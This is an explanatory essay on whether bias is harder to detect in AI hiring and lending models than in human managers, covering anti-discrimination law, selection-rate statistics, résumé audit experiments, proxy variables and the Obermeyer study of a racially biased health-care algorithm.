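# Why detecting bias in large AI models can be harder than detecting it in human decision-makers

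## How discrimination by people is defined and detected

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies from treating people worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. Lawmakers wrote most of it with human decision-makers in mind. Many organisations now use AI models for part of these decisions, and legal scholars, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether this makes discrimination harder or easier to find. The same rules apply whether a person or an AI model makes the judgement. In the United States, for example, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main statute on employment discrimination, covers AI hiring tools just as it covers any other selection procedure (National Law Review, 2026). Comparing the two has to start with how people detect discrimination by other people, which has never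 been easy.

Suppose a wholesaler advertises for sales clerks and gets 200 applications, half from men and half from women. A manager reads them and invites 60 men and 45 women to interview. A year later, the firm gives a similar set of applications to a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose AI model trained on enormous amounts of text, with a written instruction to select the strongest candidates. The model also selects 60 men and 45 women. Finding out whether either result is discriminatory involves four separate tasks, all called detecting bias.

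Someone first has to notice that something may be wrong. A woman the manager turned down knows about her own rejection, but not that 60 men got interviews. Measuring the disparity requires the records of all 200 applicants, and even then it doesn't identify the cause. The manager may have marked women down for being women, or wanted weekend experience that fewer of the women had. The men may have sent better applications, or the disparity may be due to chance. Anyone who wants a remedy then has to prove discrimination in law, under rules about what each side must show.

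Measuring a disparity in outcomes takes the same arithmetic for a manager as for a model, but finding its cause requires different methods. A manager who has read a woman's application cannot be expected to read it afresh when it returns under a man's name, whereas anyone with access to a model can repeat that test a thousand times in an afternoon. How much such a test proves is disputed, and the rejected applicant usually cannot run one.

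### What the law counts as discrimination

US law recognises two forms of discrimination. One is disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Managers commit it if they pass over women's applications because they dislike working with women, or because they believe, without any ill will, that women sell less on average. Economists call acting on the dislike taste-based discrimination and relying on group averages statistical discrimination, and they have put much effort into telling the two apart. The distinction hardly matters in law because, as *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) points out, the Civil Rights Act prohibits disparate treatment whatever the motive.

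Disparate impact, the other form, occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended it to. The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high-school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for jobs at one of its generating plants. The requirements applied to everyone, and they did not measure the ability to learn any particular job. White employees were almost ten times as likely as Black employees to meet them, according to Mondaq's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*. The Court ruled unanimously for the Black employees, who did not have to show that the company had intended to exclude them. Title VII now explicitly includes the doctrine, although the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises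 the US government on the law, has called the federal employment agency's reading of it unconstitutional.

The nearest terms in European Union law, direct and indirect discrimination, match the American terms only loosely. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment, on a protected ground, than another person gets or would get in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify the rule as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, stress that European courts fix no statistical threshold and that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, which evidence to admit and how large a disadvantage must be.

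Since few employers admit to discriminating, courts let claimants prove it in stages. The claimant first presents a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for the court to presume discrimination unless the other side answers it. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the stages for disparate impact. An employee shows that a practice leads to, for example, disproportionate hiring of men. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would have met the same need.

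In the United States, plaintiffs usually try to prove disparate treatment with the test from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case. A rejected applicant first shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was turned down, and that the employer kept looking for someone else. The employer must then state a lawful reason, and the applicant must persuade the court that this reason is a pretext. In the EU, once the facts support a presumption of discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, not just state a lawful reason. This difference matters a good deal when only a manager knows the real reason for the decision.

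### Measuring the gap

Detection starts with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision. In the wholesaler's case, it is 60% for men and 45% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that four US agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a smaller gap may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers or if a recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces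 Title VII, has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If a firm interviews three of five men and two of five women the ratio is 0.67, and inviting one more woman would close the gap entirely. A significance test deals with this by asking how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large if both groups had the same underlying probability of selection. The two-sample z-test divides the gap by its standard error:

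z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is significant if z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. For the wholesaler, p is 0.525, the standard error is about 0.071, and z is 0.15 / 0.071, or roughly 2.1.

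| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 2.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 | 60% and 45% | 0.75 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 60% and 57% | 0.95 | 3.0 | No | Yes |

With 40 applicants in each group, the same selection rates give a gap that chance would match or beat about 18% of the time. A small employer can therefore fall short of four-fifths year after year without anyone being able to rule out luck in a given year. With 5,000 in each group, a difference of three points passes the four-fifths rule comfortably and is still very unlikely to be an accident. Judges have used both methods, which often give opposite answers. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, describe how courts look to significance tests, such as Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test,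 when they decide whether a prima facie case of disparate impact exists. (For two groups the chi-squared statistic, without small-sample corrections, is simply z squared.)

A manager is harder to check than a model in one respect, because a manager makes far fewer decisions. A manager may fill four posts a year, while a firm that runs every application through one model soon has thousands of decisions from a single source. Anyone who holds those records can measure a gap in selection rates that would be indistinguishable from chance in one manager's choices. Comparing selection rates does not identify the cause of a gap, however, and equal selection rates are only one of several mathematical definitions of fairness.

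### How people find bias in people

Most cases begin with a complaint, and people need a reason to suspect discrimination before they complain. People who discriminate often provide one by making a remark, asking a woman about her plans for children, or becoming visibly unfriendly when the applicant walks in. Wachter and colleagues argue that human prejudice has always alerted its victims in this way, and that the European system of enforcement depends on it. The American system appears to depend on it too, since the authorities seldom act without a complaint. An EEOC commissioner can file a charge when nobody has complained, and the agency can open its own investigations into age discrimination or unequal pay. Kline and colleagues report that the EEOC averaged 13 such charges and 138 such investigations a year nationwide between 2016 and 2019.

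Sometimes the evidence that first suggests discrimination is also enough to prove it. In a 2019 case against Sactacular Holdings, a chain of adult shops, the EEOC alleged that employees at two separate stores had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. More often, a claimant has to compare herself with a colleague, such as a man with the same job, experience and record who got the promotion she wanted. The employer can nearly always point to some difference between them other than sex.

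Interview notes, score sheets and emails between managers can help to detect discrimination. In a lawsuit, the claimant can demand these documents and her lawyer can question the manager under oath. But *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why testimony settles so little. People accused of breaking the law hide their motives, and people who are trying to be honest may not know why they chose as they did, since much of choosing is automatic and they put the reasons together afterwards. This point rests on a large body of work in psychology and is central to the argument that the human decision-maker is the real black box. It is a problem for attribution in particular, because a manager's sincere account of her reasons may be wrong and there is no underlying record to check it against.

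Statistics on outcomes can provide evidence of discrimination without testimony, at least when the disparity is large. The EEOC's compliance manual gives the example of a company where Black people made up 20% of applicants for manufacturing jobs and 22% of the available workers, but none of the 87 jobs filled over six years went to a Black applicant. If each job had gone to an applicant drawn at random, the probability of that outcome would be 0.8 to the power of 87, or about four in a billion. Courts, including the Supreme Court in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), have accepted large disparities as prima facie evidence of intentional discrimination.

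Ordinary gaps are much easier to dispute. An employer sees references, interviews and work samples that never reach a data set, so any gap that remains after an outsider adjusts for education and experience may reflect something only the employer saw. Collecting more records helps only if they include the missing information. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the employer sees.

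### Experiments with names

Before 1964, US job advertisements could openly state a racial preference, so detecting it required no special method. Later researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one from a minority and one white, to apply for the same jobs. But no two actors are identical, and these actors knew the purpose of the study, so they could unintentionally influence the results. In a correspondence experiment, the researcher instead sends matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses.

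The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and used a street survey in Chicago to check that people associated them with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are common mostly among Black men, because many respondents did not perceive them as Black names.

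Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with white names and 6.45% of the same number with Black names. A white applicant would therefore need to send about ten résumés to get one callback, and a Black applicant about fifteen. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but the rise for Black names, from 6.2% to 6.7%, was too small to distinguish from chance. Because the names were assigned at random, regardless of the résumés' content, the experiment shows that they caused the gap, and there is hardly any stronger evidence for the cause of a disparity in human decisions.

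It is less certain what exactly a name conveys. An employer who reads "Latoya" may infer a poor background as well as a race, and may be reacting to the poverty. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this using the education of mothers who had given their babies each name. If class explained the gap, names with better-educated mothers should have done better within each race, but the correlations were slightly negative. The test is weak, because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each male name on about 70. The Black and white names also do not overlap in mothers' education. Even for Carrie, the white name lowest on this measure, 81% of mothers had finished high school, against 77% for Rasheed, the highest Black name with data. The experiment therefore never compares a Black and a white name of the same apparent class. Addresses were assigned to the résumés at random, and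 employers preferred applicants from richer and whiter neighbourhoods. This makes the postcode a possible proxy, an input that is not itself a protected characteristic but carries information about one. A good address helped Black names no more than white ones, which is some further evidence that employers were not worried mainly about class.

The experiment has other limits, which its designers list. A callback is not a job offer, and some employers may not have noticed the names. People also find work through friends and relatives, which an experiment with invented résumés cannot test. The most serious limit for anyone who wants to hold a particular employer to account is how little the results show about each one. For 83% of advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the white names in 8.4% of cases and the Black names in 3.5%, but four résumés per advertisement are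 too few to show which employers would have done the same again.

Kline and colleagues designed their experiment to measure discrimination at individual firms. Between 2019 and 2021 they sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, aiming for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county. Each job was to receive eight applications, sent in pairs with one Black name and one white name, with a day or two between pairs to avoid suspicion. They also randomly varied sex, age and other traits. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other traits, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, much larger than chance could explain.

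The racial gap varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. Anyone who looked only at the average would have concluded that there was no sex discrimination.

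Testing each firm separately was not enough to identify which ones discriminated. Each company received about 775 applications. If one treats these as independent, a simple z-test would miss any gap smaller than about six percentage points, though the pairing of applications within jobs improves on that somewhat. The researchers therefore used the spread of gaps across all 108 firms to estimate the probability that each one discriminated. They set the cut-off so that no more than about 5% of the firms they flagged were expected to be errors. Twenty-three firms met the cut-off for discrimination against Black applicants.

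Kline and colleagues say that the experiment cannot reveal which policies or practices produced a firm's callback gap. The gaps varied little with the outside software that ran the firms' hiring websites, which led them to doubt that screening algorithms explained the differences between firms. The gaps were smaller where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers, a hint that human-resources practice matters. The method cannot test individual managers, because eight applications per job are far too few and eight hundred would expose the test. It is also unsettled whether organisations that run such tests have standing to sue, and unclear whether the results could win a case without other evidence.

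The two experiments also show that the four-fifths rule is poorly suited to detecting disparate treatment. The rule is a screen for disparate impact and flags impact ratios below 0.8. If callbacks are treated as selections, the ratio is 0.67 for Boston and Chicago but 0.92 for the 108 large firms, so an investigator who relied on the rule would not have flagged the large firms. Yet an employer who rejects people because of the race their names suggest is engaging in disparate treatment, however small the gap.

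### Two kinds of AI model

Either of two kinds of system may replace the manager. The older kind is a purpose-built screening model, which predicts one outcome, such as job performance or loan default, from a fixed set of inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues divide it into two algorithms. The "trainer" takes records of past cases, such as the work histories of former sales staff and the revenue each brought in, and searches for the formula that best predicts the chosen outcome. The result is the "screener", which gives each new applicant a score. People choose the outcome, the inputs and the past cases, and any of these choices can introduce bias. If the outcome is performance ratings from a prejudiced supervisor, the screener will reproduce that prejudice. However, each choice can leave a record, and an investigator who obtains the records can ask whether it was sensible to predict revenue,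 or run the screener again with one input changed. The screening model is therefore easier for that investigator to check than the manager, though not for the applicant.

A large language model can assess job applicants even if no one has trained it on records of who did well in the job. Its developer trains it first to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing, and then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. The employer writes an instruction in ordinary language and attaches the résumé, including the name unless someone has removed it. The model returns text, such as a score, a ranking or a paragraph of reasons, and may also draft the rejection letter.

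An investigator can still change an applicant's name and run the model again. But asking which outcome the model was built to predict is not useful, because it was built to predict text, and its training data include a large part of what people have published online. The company that built the model is usually not the one using it to judge applicants, so the investigator may need records from both. Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about screening models and said that other kinds of algorithm would need their own analysis.

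## The case that AI models are harder to check than people

The argument that AI models are harder to check than people comes mostly from legal scholars, who tend to start from the rejected applicant's position. An investigator with access to the wholesaler's model can run it as often as she likes, but the woman it turned down has only a two-line email to go on. Wachter and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. European anti-discrimination law depends on victims sensing unfair treatment and, they add, on judges seeing from the facts why it might be unfair. They conclude that automated decisions make this reliance on intuition "useless". Most of these arguments were made before LLMs were used in hiring, with narrower systems in mind.

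### What the applicant cannot see

People often discover unfair treatment by comparing what they get with what others get, such as promotions at work or prices in a supermarket. Wachter and colleagues argue that automation makes these comparisons harder. An online shopper sees only her own price, and a job seeker doesn't notice an advertisement she was never shown. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, describes two studies that support this point. Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta found that users identified as male received more advertisements for a coaching service promoting highly paid jobs. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that an advertisement for careers in science and technology reached women far less often than men. The researchers could compare many users at once, but no woman could have noticed either pattern from her own screen.

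A rejection by a manager can be just as uninformative. In the experiment in Boston and Chicago, employers who passed over résumés with Black names simply didn't call, and a real applicant in that position would have had no reason to suspect anything. But managers sometimes reveal their bias when they talk to colleagues or applicants, as the staff of Sactacular's shops allegedly did. An applicant therefore loses little evidence when a model replaces a manager who only reads résumés, but much more when it replaces one who also conducts the interviews.

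Asking the employer for the comparison may not work either. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a German company did not have to tell a rejected applicant whether it had hired someone else. Wachter and colleagues cite the case to show how data protection keeps evidence from claimants, but the ruling protects a manager's decisions as much as a model's. They also note that courts may presume discrimination when an employer refuses to hand over relevant information, which helps claimants whether a manager or a model made the decision.

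### A rule that nobody wrote down

Suppose the applicant does suspect the model. Wachter and colleagues compare her with a woman who knows that an employer hires only people taller than 1.80 metres. Public statistics on height show that this rule excludes far more women than men, so the second woman can make her case without seeing company records. (The example comes from a dispute over Lufthansa's minimum height of 1.65 metres for pilots, which reached Germany's Federal Labour Court in 2016.) The woman whom the model rejected does not know which attributes counted against her, whether they are more common among women, who else the model assessed, or how the other applicants did.

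This also makes it difficult to choose the right statistics. EU courts compare the groups that a rule could affect, so figures for the wrong population are no use. The Court of Justice once rejected evidence that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the rule in dispute applied to all of Germany. When a rule appears in a statute or a contract, a claimant can read how far it extends. Wachter and colleagues ask which population would be the right one for a job at Amazon. It might be everyone in the world who could have seen the advertisement, everyone who applied, or only applicants with the minimum qualifications, and these could give different answers.

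Courts have assessed complicated systems by examining their parts separately. In a Hungarian case about public housing, the adjudicators could treat the system as a collection of policies and ask whether each one was lawful. Each policy was simple enough for common sense to help. A model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score often cannot be divided this way, because the effect of one input can depend on the values of all the others.

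These obstacles make a model harder for an applicant to check than a written rule, but many managers do not follow a written rule. A manager who invites 45 of 100 women because they seemed right for the job has not stated a requirement such as a minimum height, and no court can divide her impression into separate policies. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this ambiguity makes human discrimination extraordinarily hard to establish. On this point, then, a model is no harder for the applicant to check than the manager's judgement it usually replaces.

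### How a model becomes biased by accident

The people who build a biased model may never have wanted that result, so there may be no obvious suspect, as there is with a biased manager. The standard explanation comes from *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), and Kim builds on it. It concerns purpose-built models, whose makers must define "good employee" as something a computer can count, such as sales, speed or length of service. That choice can itself do harm. If a firm's unpredictable shifts drive out people who look after children, a model that predicts length of service will tend to mark women down.

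Training data can introduce further bias through mistakes and gaps, as well as through prejudiced supervisors' ratings. Kim reports that mistakes in records are more common for people with two surnames, who are disproportionately Hispanic, and for people who have changed their names, who are disproportionately women. Some groups hardly appear in the data. For example, a recruiter who looks for online signs of interest in a job will underestimate interest in places with poor broadband.

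The makers also select the features, the attributes the model takes into account. If they leave out whatever separates strong from weak candidates within a group, the model can only generalise about the group. A feature that does predict performance may also be a proxy for group membership. Evolv, a workforce analytics company, found that how far people lived from work predicted how long they would stay in a job. It decided not to use the finding because housing patterns are correlated with race. Another employer might use such a feature without noticing the problem, or choose it deliberately to disguise discrimination.

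Barocas and Selbst conclude that the source of such discrimination can be unusually hard to identify, or to explain to a court. Part of this problem also arises with people. *Discrimination by Database* (Grimmelmann, 2014), a review of their paper, calls Big Data "surprisingly human". A manager, too, bases her idea of a good clerk on the clerks she happens to have known. But a model may combine the ratings of hundreds of supervisors, so that individual acts of discrimination can no longer be distinguished in the data. However, the choices behind a model can leave records, unlike a manager's prejudices.

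Deleting race and sex from the data does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Kim gives the example of military service, to which one can add some invented numbers. Suppose service raises later job performance by 8 points for Black workers and lowers it by 2 points for white workers, and nine in ten workers in the data are white. A simple model without information on race estimates one effect for everybody. If the same share of each group has served, that effect is:

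0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1

The model would mark down everyone who had served, including Black applicants, for whom service is a strong recommendation. An investigator who only checked whether race was among the inputs would find nothing wrong.

### Too many proxies to list

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) take the argument about proxies much further in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*. They describe a lender whose model predicts default without using race. The model learns that people who shop at certain stores, bank with certain banks or live in certain districts default more often. These facts predict default partly because they reveal information about race, through segregated housing, inherited wealth and unequal access to credit, so the model has in effect re-created the racial category. Since race in the United States is connected with almost everything, down to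 how people talk and what music they like, Banks and colleagues think there are too many relevant variables for anyone to catalogue.

Common sense doesn't help a judge much with such variables. In *Schnorbus* (2000), the Court of Justice needed no statistics to see that preferring job applicants who had done military service put women at a disadvantage, because in Germany only men had to serve. Kim reports research on Facebook which found that liking a page called "I Love Being a Mom" predicted low intelligence and liking curly fries predicted high intelligence. An employer who relied on the first would obviously disadvantage women, but nobody can work out by common sense which groups like curly fries.

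Even a complete list of correlations would not show which ones are acceptable. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that accurate predictions often require factors that are correlated with a protected characteristic. There is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be to be worrying, or how relevant a factor must be to justify using it anyway.

A loan officer may also react to an accent or an address without thinking about race, and no one can list everything that influenced her. But she works from a limited number of facts, most of which mean something to other people, so a judge can recognise a proxy for race more easily in her decisions than in a model's. Investigators with the data have an advantage over the judge because they can calculate how strongly each input is associated with race.

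Wachter et al. and Banks et al. add that models may disadvantage groups that no law protects, such as users of a particular web browser. Better detection would not help those groups, because the law does not forbid treating them worse.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

An explanation of the model's decision might make up for some of this. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell gives three reasons people cannot get one: companies keep their models secret, most people lack the training to read code, and a model that has learned from very many variables may work in a way that doesn't match human reasoning.

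Secrecy affects applicants most, because a court can order a company to disclose its model, just as it can order the disclosure of a manager's emails. Lack of expertise is largely a matter of money. Any employment lawyer can cross-examine a manager, but she will need a statistician to examine a model, and few people just turned down for a clerk's job can pay for one. Complexity remains a problem even for an expert with full access, though the expert can still change an input and see what happens. Human decisions pose much the same problem, since managers cannot observe the processes behind their own decisions either.

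### Measuring a disparity and proving a case

Very little of the argument is about measuring disparities. Wachter and colleagues expect statistics to become more important, because they may be the only way to detect automated discrimination. They want companies to build systems that routinely produce standard figures, including conditional demographic disparity. They worry that, unless regulators intervene, only the companies that run the systems will have the access and expertise to produce this evidence. Employers likewise control the records of their managers' decisions. European data protection law makes both people and AI models harder to check, because it limits the collection of the sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, needed to compare groups.

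In the United States, a claimant with good statistics still has to overcome the employer's defence that the practice is job-related. Kim argues that disparate impact doctrine fits data-driven models poorly at this stage. Courts developed it largely for written tests and requirements, such as those at Duke Power, and psychologists had professional standards for judging whether a test measured a relevant ability. A model built by searching data for anything that predicts performance will necessarily use inputs that are correlated with the job, so Kim calls it "tautological" to ask whether the model is job-related in that sense. She would instead require the employer to prove that the correlation reflects a real cause that will persist, rather than a flaw in the data.

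Kim also relies on the legal scholar Michael Selmi, who argues that the doctrine worked in the early cases because the practice was specific, causation was easy to determine and the employer's reasons were clear. Few claims have succeeded outside those cases. Data-driven models usually lack these three features. Managers' impressions do too, so the doctrine was already weak against subjective human decisions.

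Her point about undetected mistakes also applies to both models and people. When a bank wrongly flags a card payment as fraud, the customer complains and the bank can correct its model. But an employer that wrongly rejects a clerk never sees the clerk's work, so it never learns of the mistake, whether a model or a manager made it.

### When a person and a model decide together

Banks and colleagues expect human and AI decisions to become so intertwined that people will find it difficult or impossible to tell them apart. Kim describes an early example. Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black Americans brought up more advertisements for criminal background checks than searches for white names. Kim suggests that even an employer without prejudice might respond to these advertisements by checking Black applicants more often, and would then find more criminal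 records among them.

At the wholesaler, the model might score all 200 applications, and the manager might then read the 140 with the highest scores, see those scores as she reads, and invite 105 people. An investigator can run the model again, but that tests only the scores. The investigator can also question the manager, who may not know how much a score of six out of ten affected how she read a résumé. To separate the model's influence from the manager's own judgment, the investigator would need to know how the manager would have judged the same applications without the scores, and it is too late to find out once the manager has seen them. The employer could have hidden the scores of a random selection of applicants from the manager to allow this comparison, but it has little reason to do so unless someone requires it.

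Without advance preparation, a decision that a person and a model make together is harder to attribute than one the model makes alone, because rerunning the model no longer reproduces the decision. Employers have always divided decisions among several people, and tracing one colleague's influence on another is also difficult.

### What large language models change

Barocas and Selbst describe mechanisms in which somebody chooses an outcome to predict and a set of inputs, but a wholesaler that uses an LLM has chosen neither in that sense. Julian Nyarko, a Stanford law professor who studies LLMs, says in Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law* that their bias often operates through association rather than instruction. A user may see a name as neutral, but the model may connect it with many social and economic characteristics and treat it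 as a proxy for them. The resulting disparity may come from the training data, the model's structure, later training to fit human preferences, the context of use, or a combination of these.

This makes attribution harder than it was for purpose-built models. Evolv, for example, could leave one variable out of its algorithm. If an employer deletes the name and address from a résumé, the LLM still processes the applicant's schools, hobbies, career breaks and writing style. There is no fixed list of inputs to check for proxies. Banks and colleagues expect the risk to grow as developers train models on images, audio and video as well as text.

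LLMs, however, weaken the older argument in one respect. Kim was writing about companies such as Gild, which calculated around 300 variables about each person, including which websites they spent time on. No manager would have looked at such data. An LLM that receives only a résumé works from the same document as the manager, and it has learned its associations largely from what people have written. A judge may therefore recognise many of its biases, if someone could show that they affected the decision. To show this, Nyarko recommends audits under controlled conditions. These can reveal that a model systematically treats similar people differently even when nobody can inspect its workings, although they do not settle what fairness should mean.

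## The case that AI models are easier to check than people

People who think AI models are easier to check than managers usually argue from the investigator's position, not the applicant's. Suppose a court or regulator allows an investigation into why the wholesaler invited 60 men and only 45 women. The investigator can question a manager and read her notes, but can run the selection again if a model made it. Kleinberg and colleagues give the fullest version of this argument. They claim that proving discrimination will be easier when an algorithm is involved, "or at least it should be, and can be made to be", and much of their argument depends on that qualification.

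Their doubts about the manager come from psychology. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The subjects kept denying that the bystanders had influenced them, even after the experimenters had asked in every way they could think of. A manager who says that an applicant's sex made no difference may also be sincere but wrong. Her past decisions may not settle the matter either. If a firm has hired ten people for a job in five years, and 20 qualifications might plausibly matter, no statistician can tell whether it passed over a similarly qualified woman.

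Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms are opaque too. They describe it as mathematically impossible for anyone, however skilled, to work out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. But an investigator who can run the algorithm can find out whether it would have selected an applicant if she had finished high school or had a different name, while a manager asked the same question can only guess.

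### Tracing a gap to its source

Showing that a feature affects the decision does not explain how it came to do so. For purpose-built screening models, Kleinberg and colleagues answer this by distinguishing the trainer from the screener. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training procedure, including the past cases. Those choices determine the screener, which cannot add a bias of its own. Any gap between groups must then come from one of those choices or from existing differences between the groups.

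The choice of which outcome to measure can put women at a disadvantage even in a simple job. A data-entry firm could judge its workers by how much data they enter or by how many hours they are at work, and judging by hours may favour men if women have more duties at home.

The choice of inputs can do similar damage. An employer might collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of the two-year and for-profit colleges that Black students attend at higher rates. Another might record where applicants went to high school but not how well they did there, so the model cannot identify a strong student from a poor school.

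Problems with the past cases are harder to spot. Suppose a recruiter feels threatened by very competent women and hires women only if they interviewed badly. If the data leave out the interviews, a model trained on the people he hired will underrate women compared with men who have the same résumé. A builder could also train the model carelessly or hide a penalty for women in the code. An outside expert with the same data can check for either problem by training her own model. If hers predicts the chosen outcome much better, she has reason to suspect the firm's. She can also run the firm's trainer on invented data in which Black workers outperform white ones, and see whether the resulting screener still prefers white applicants.

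If the wholesaler had used a screening model, an investigator could divide up its gap, as in this invented example. There are 100 applicants of each sex, and every version of the model selects 105 people.

| Version of the model | Men selected | Women selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As used, predicting hours at work | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Predicting sales revenue instead | 56 | 49 | 7 |
| Also using part-time sales experience | 54 | 51 | 3 |
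| Trained again by an outside expert | 54 | 51 | 3 |

Eight points of the 15-point gap come from the choice of outcome, four from a missing input and none from careless training. The other three points may reflect real differences between the applicants, which don't by themselves prove discrimination, though earlier discrimination may have caused them. Those three points could also come from distorted past cases, as with the threatened recruiter. Changing the inputs before the outcome might have divided the gap differently, so the employer's expert could dispute these figures. But nobody can do even a rough version of this calculation for the manager.

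The builders of a screening model also have to specify the outcome it predicts, and a lawyer can question that choice. If an employer chose punctuality in order to exclude women and claims to value it above everything else, years of its own performance reviews and promotions may contradict the claim. The reruns also show how much revenue the employer would lose by narrowing the gap, which helps a court judge a defence of business necessity.

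### What a hospital's records showed

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues carried out this kind of investigation in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assessed about 200 million people a year in the United States.

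The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the model's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the model's inputs, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

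The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. If R is the score and Y is what happens to the patient in the following year, the test for an unbiased score is:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The test is whether patients with the same score have the same average Y, whatever their race. The model nearly passed when Y was medical spending, which averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients at the median score. It failed when Y was illness, since Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

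The model's manufacturer had trained it to predict spending because sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. Accurate spending predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

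They then trained new models on different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total spending and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. They could also measure the drawback of the change, which was that the highest-risk group's share of all spending fell from 16.5% under the first model to 12.1% under the second.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and spending reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

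Changing a patient's race and running the model again would not have revealed this bias, because the manufacturer had left race out of the inputs and the score would have stayed the same. The researchers found the bias because they could compare scores with patients' health. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, point out more generally that estimating the effect of race can miss bias in decisions that are formally race-blind. They propose measuring whether similarly qualified people are treated differently, which works for people's decisions as well as models'.

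Obermeyer and colleagues could find out much less about the doctors than about the model. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the model's bias, but the difference was not statistically significant in their reported test. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules and on human factors missing from the data. The researchers could not give the doctors a new outcome to predict, as they could with the model.

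### A covert operation and a statistical exercise

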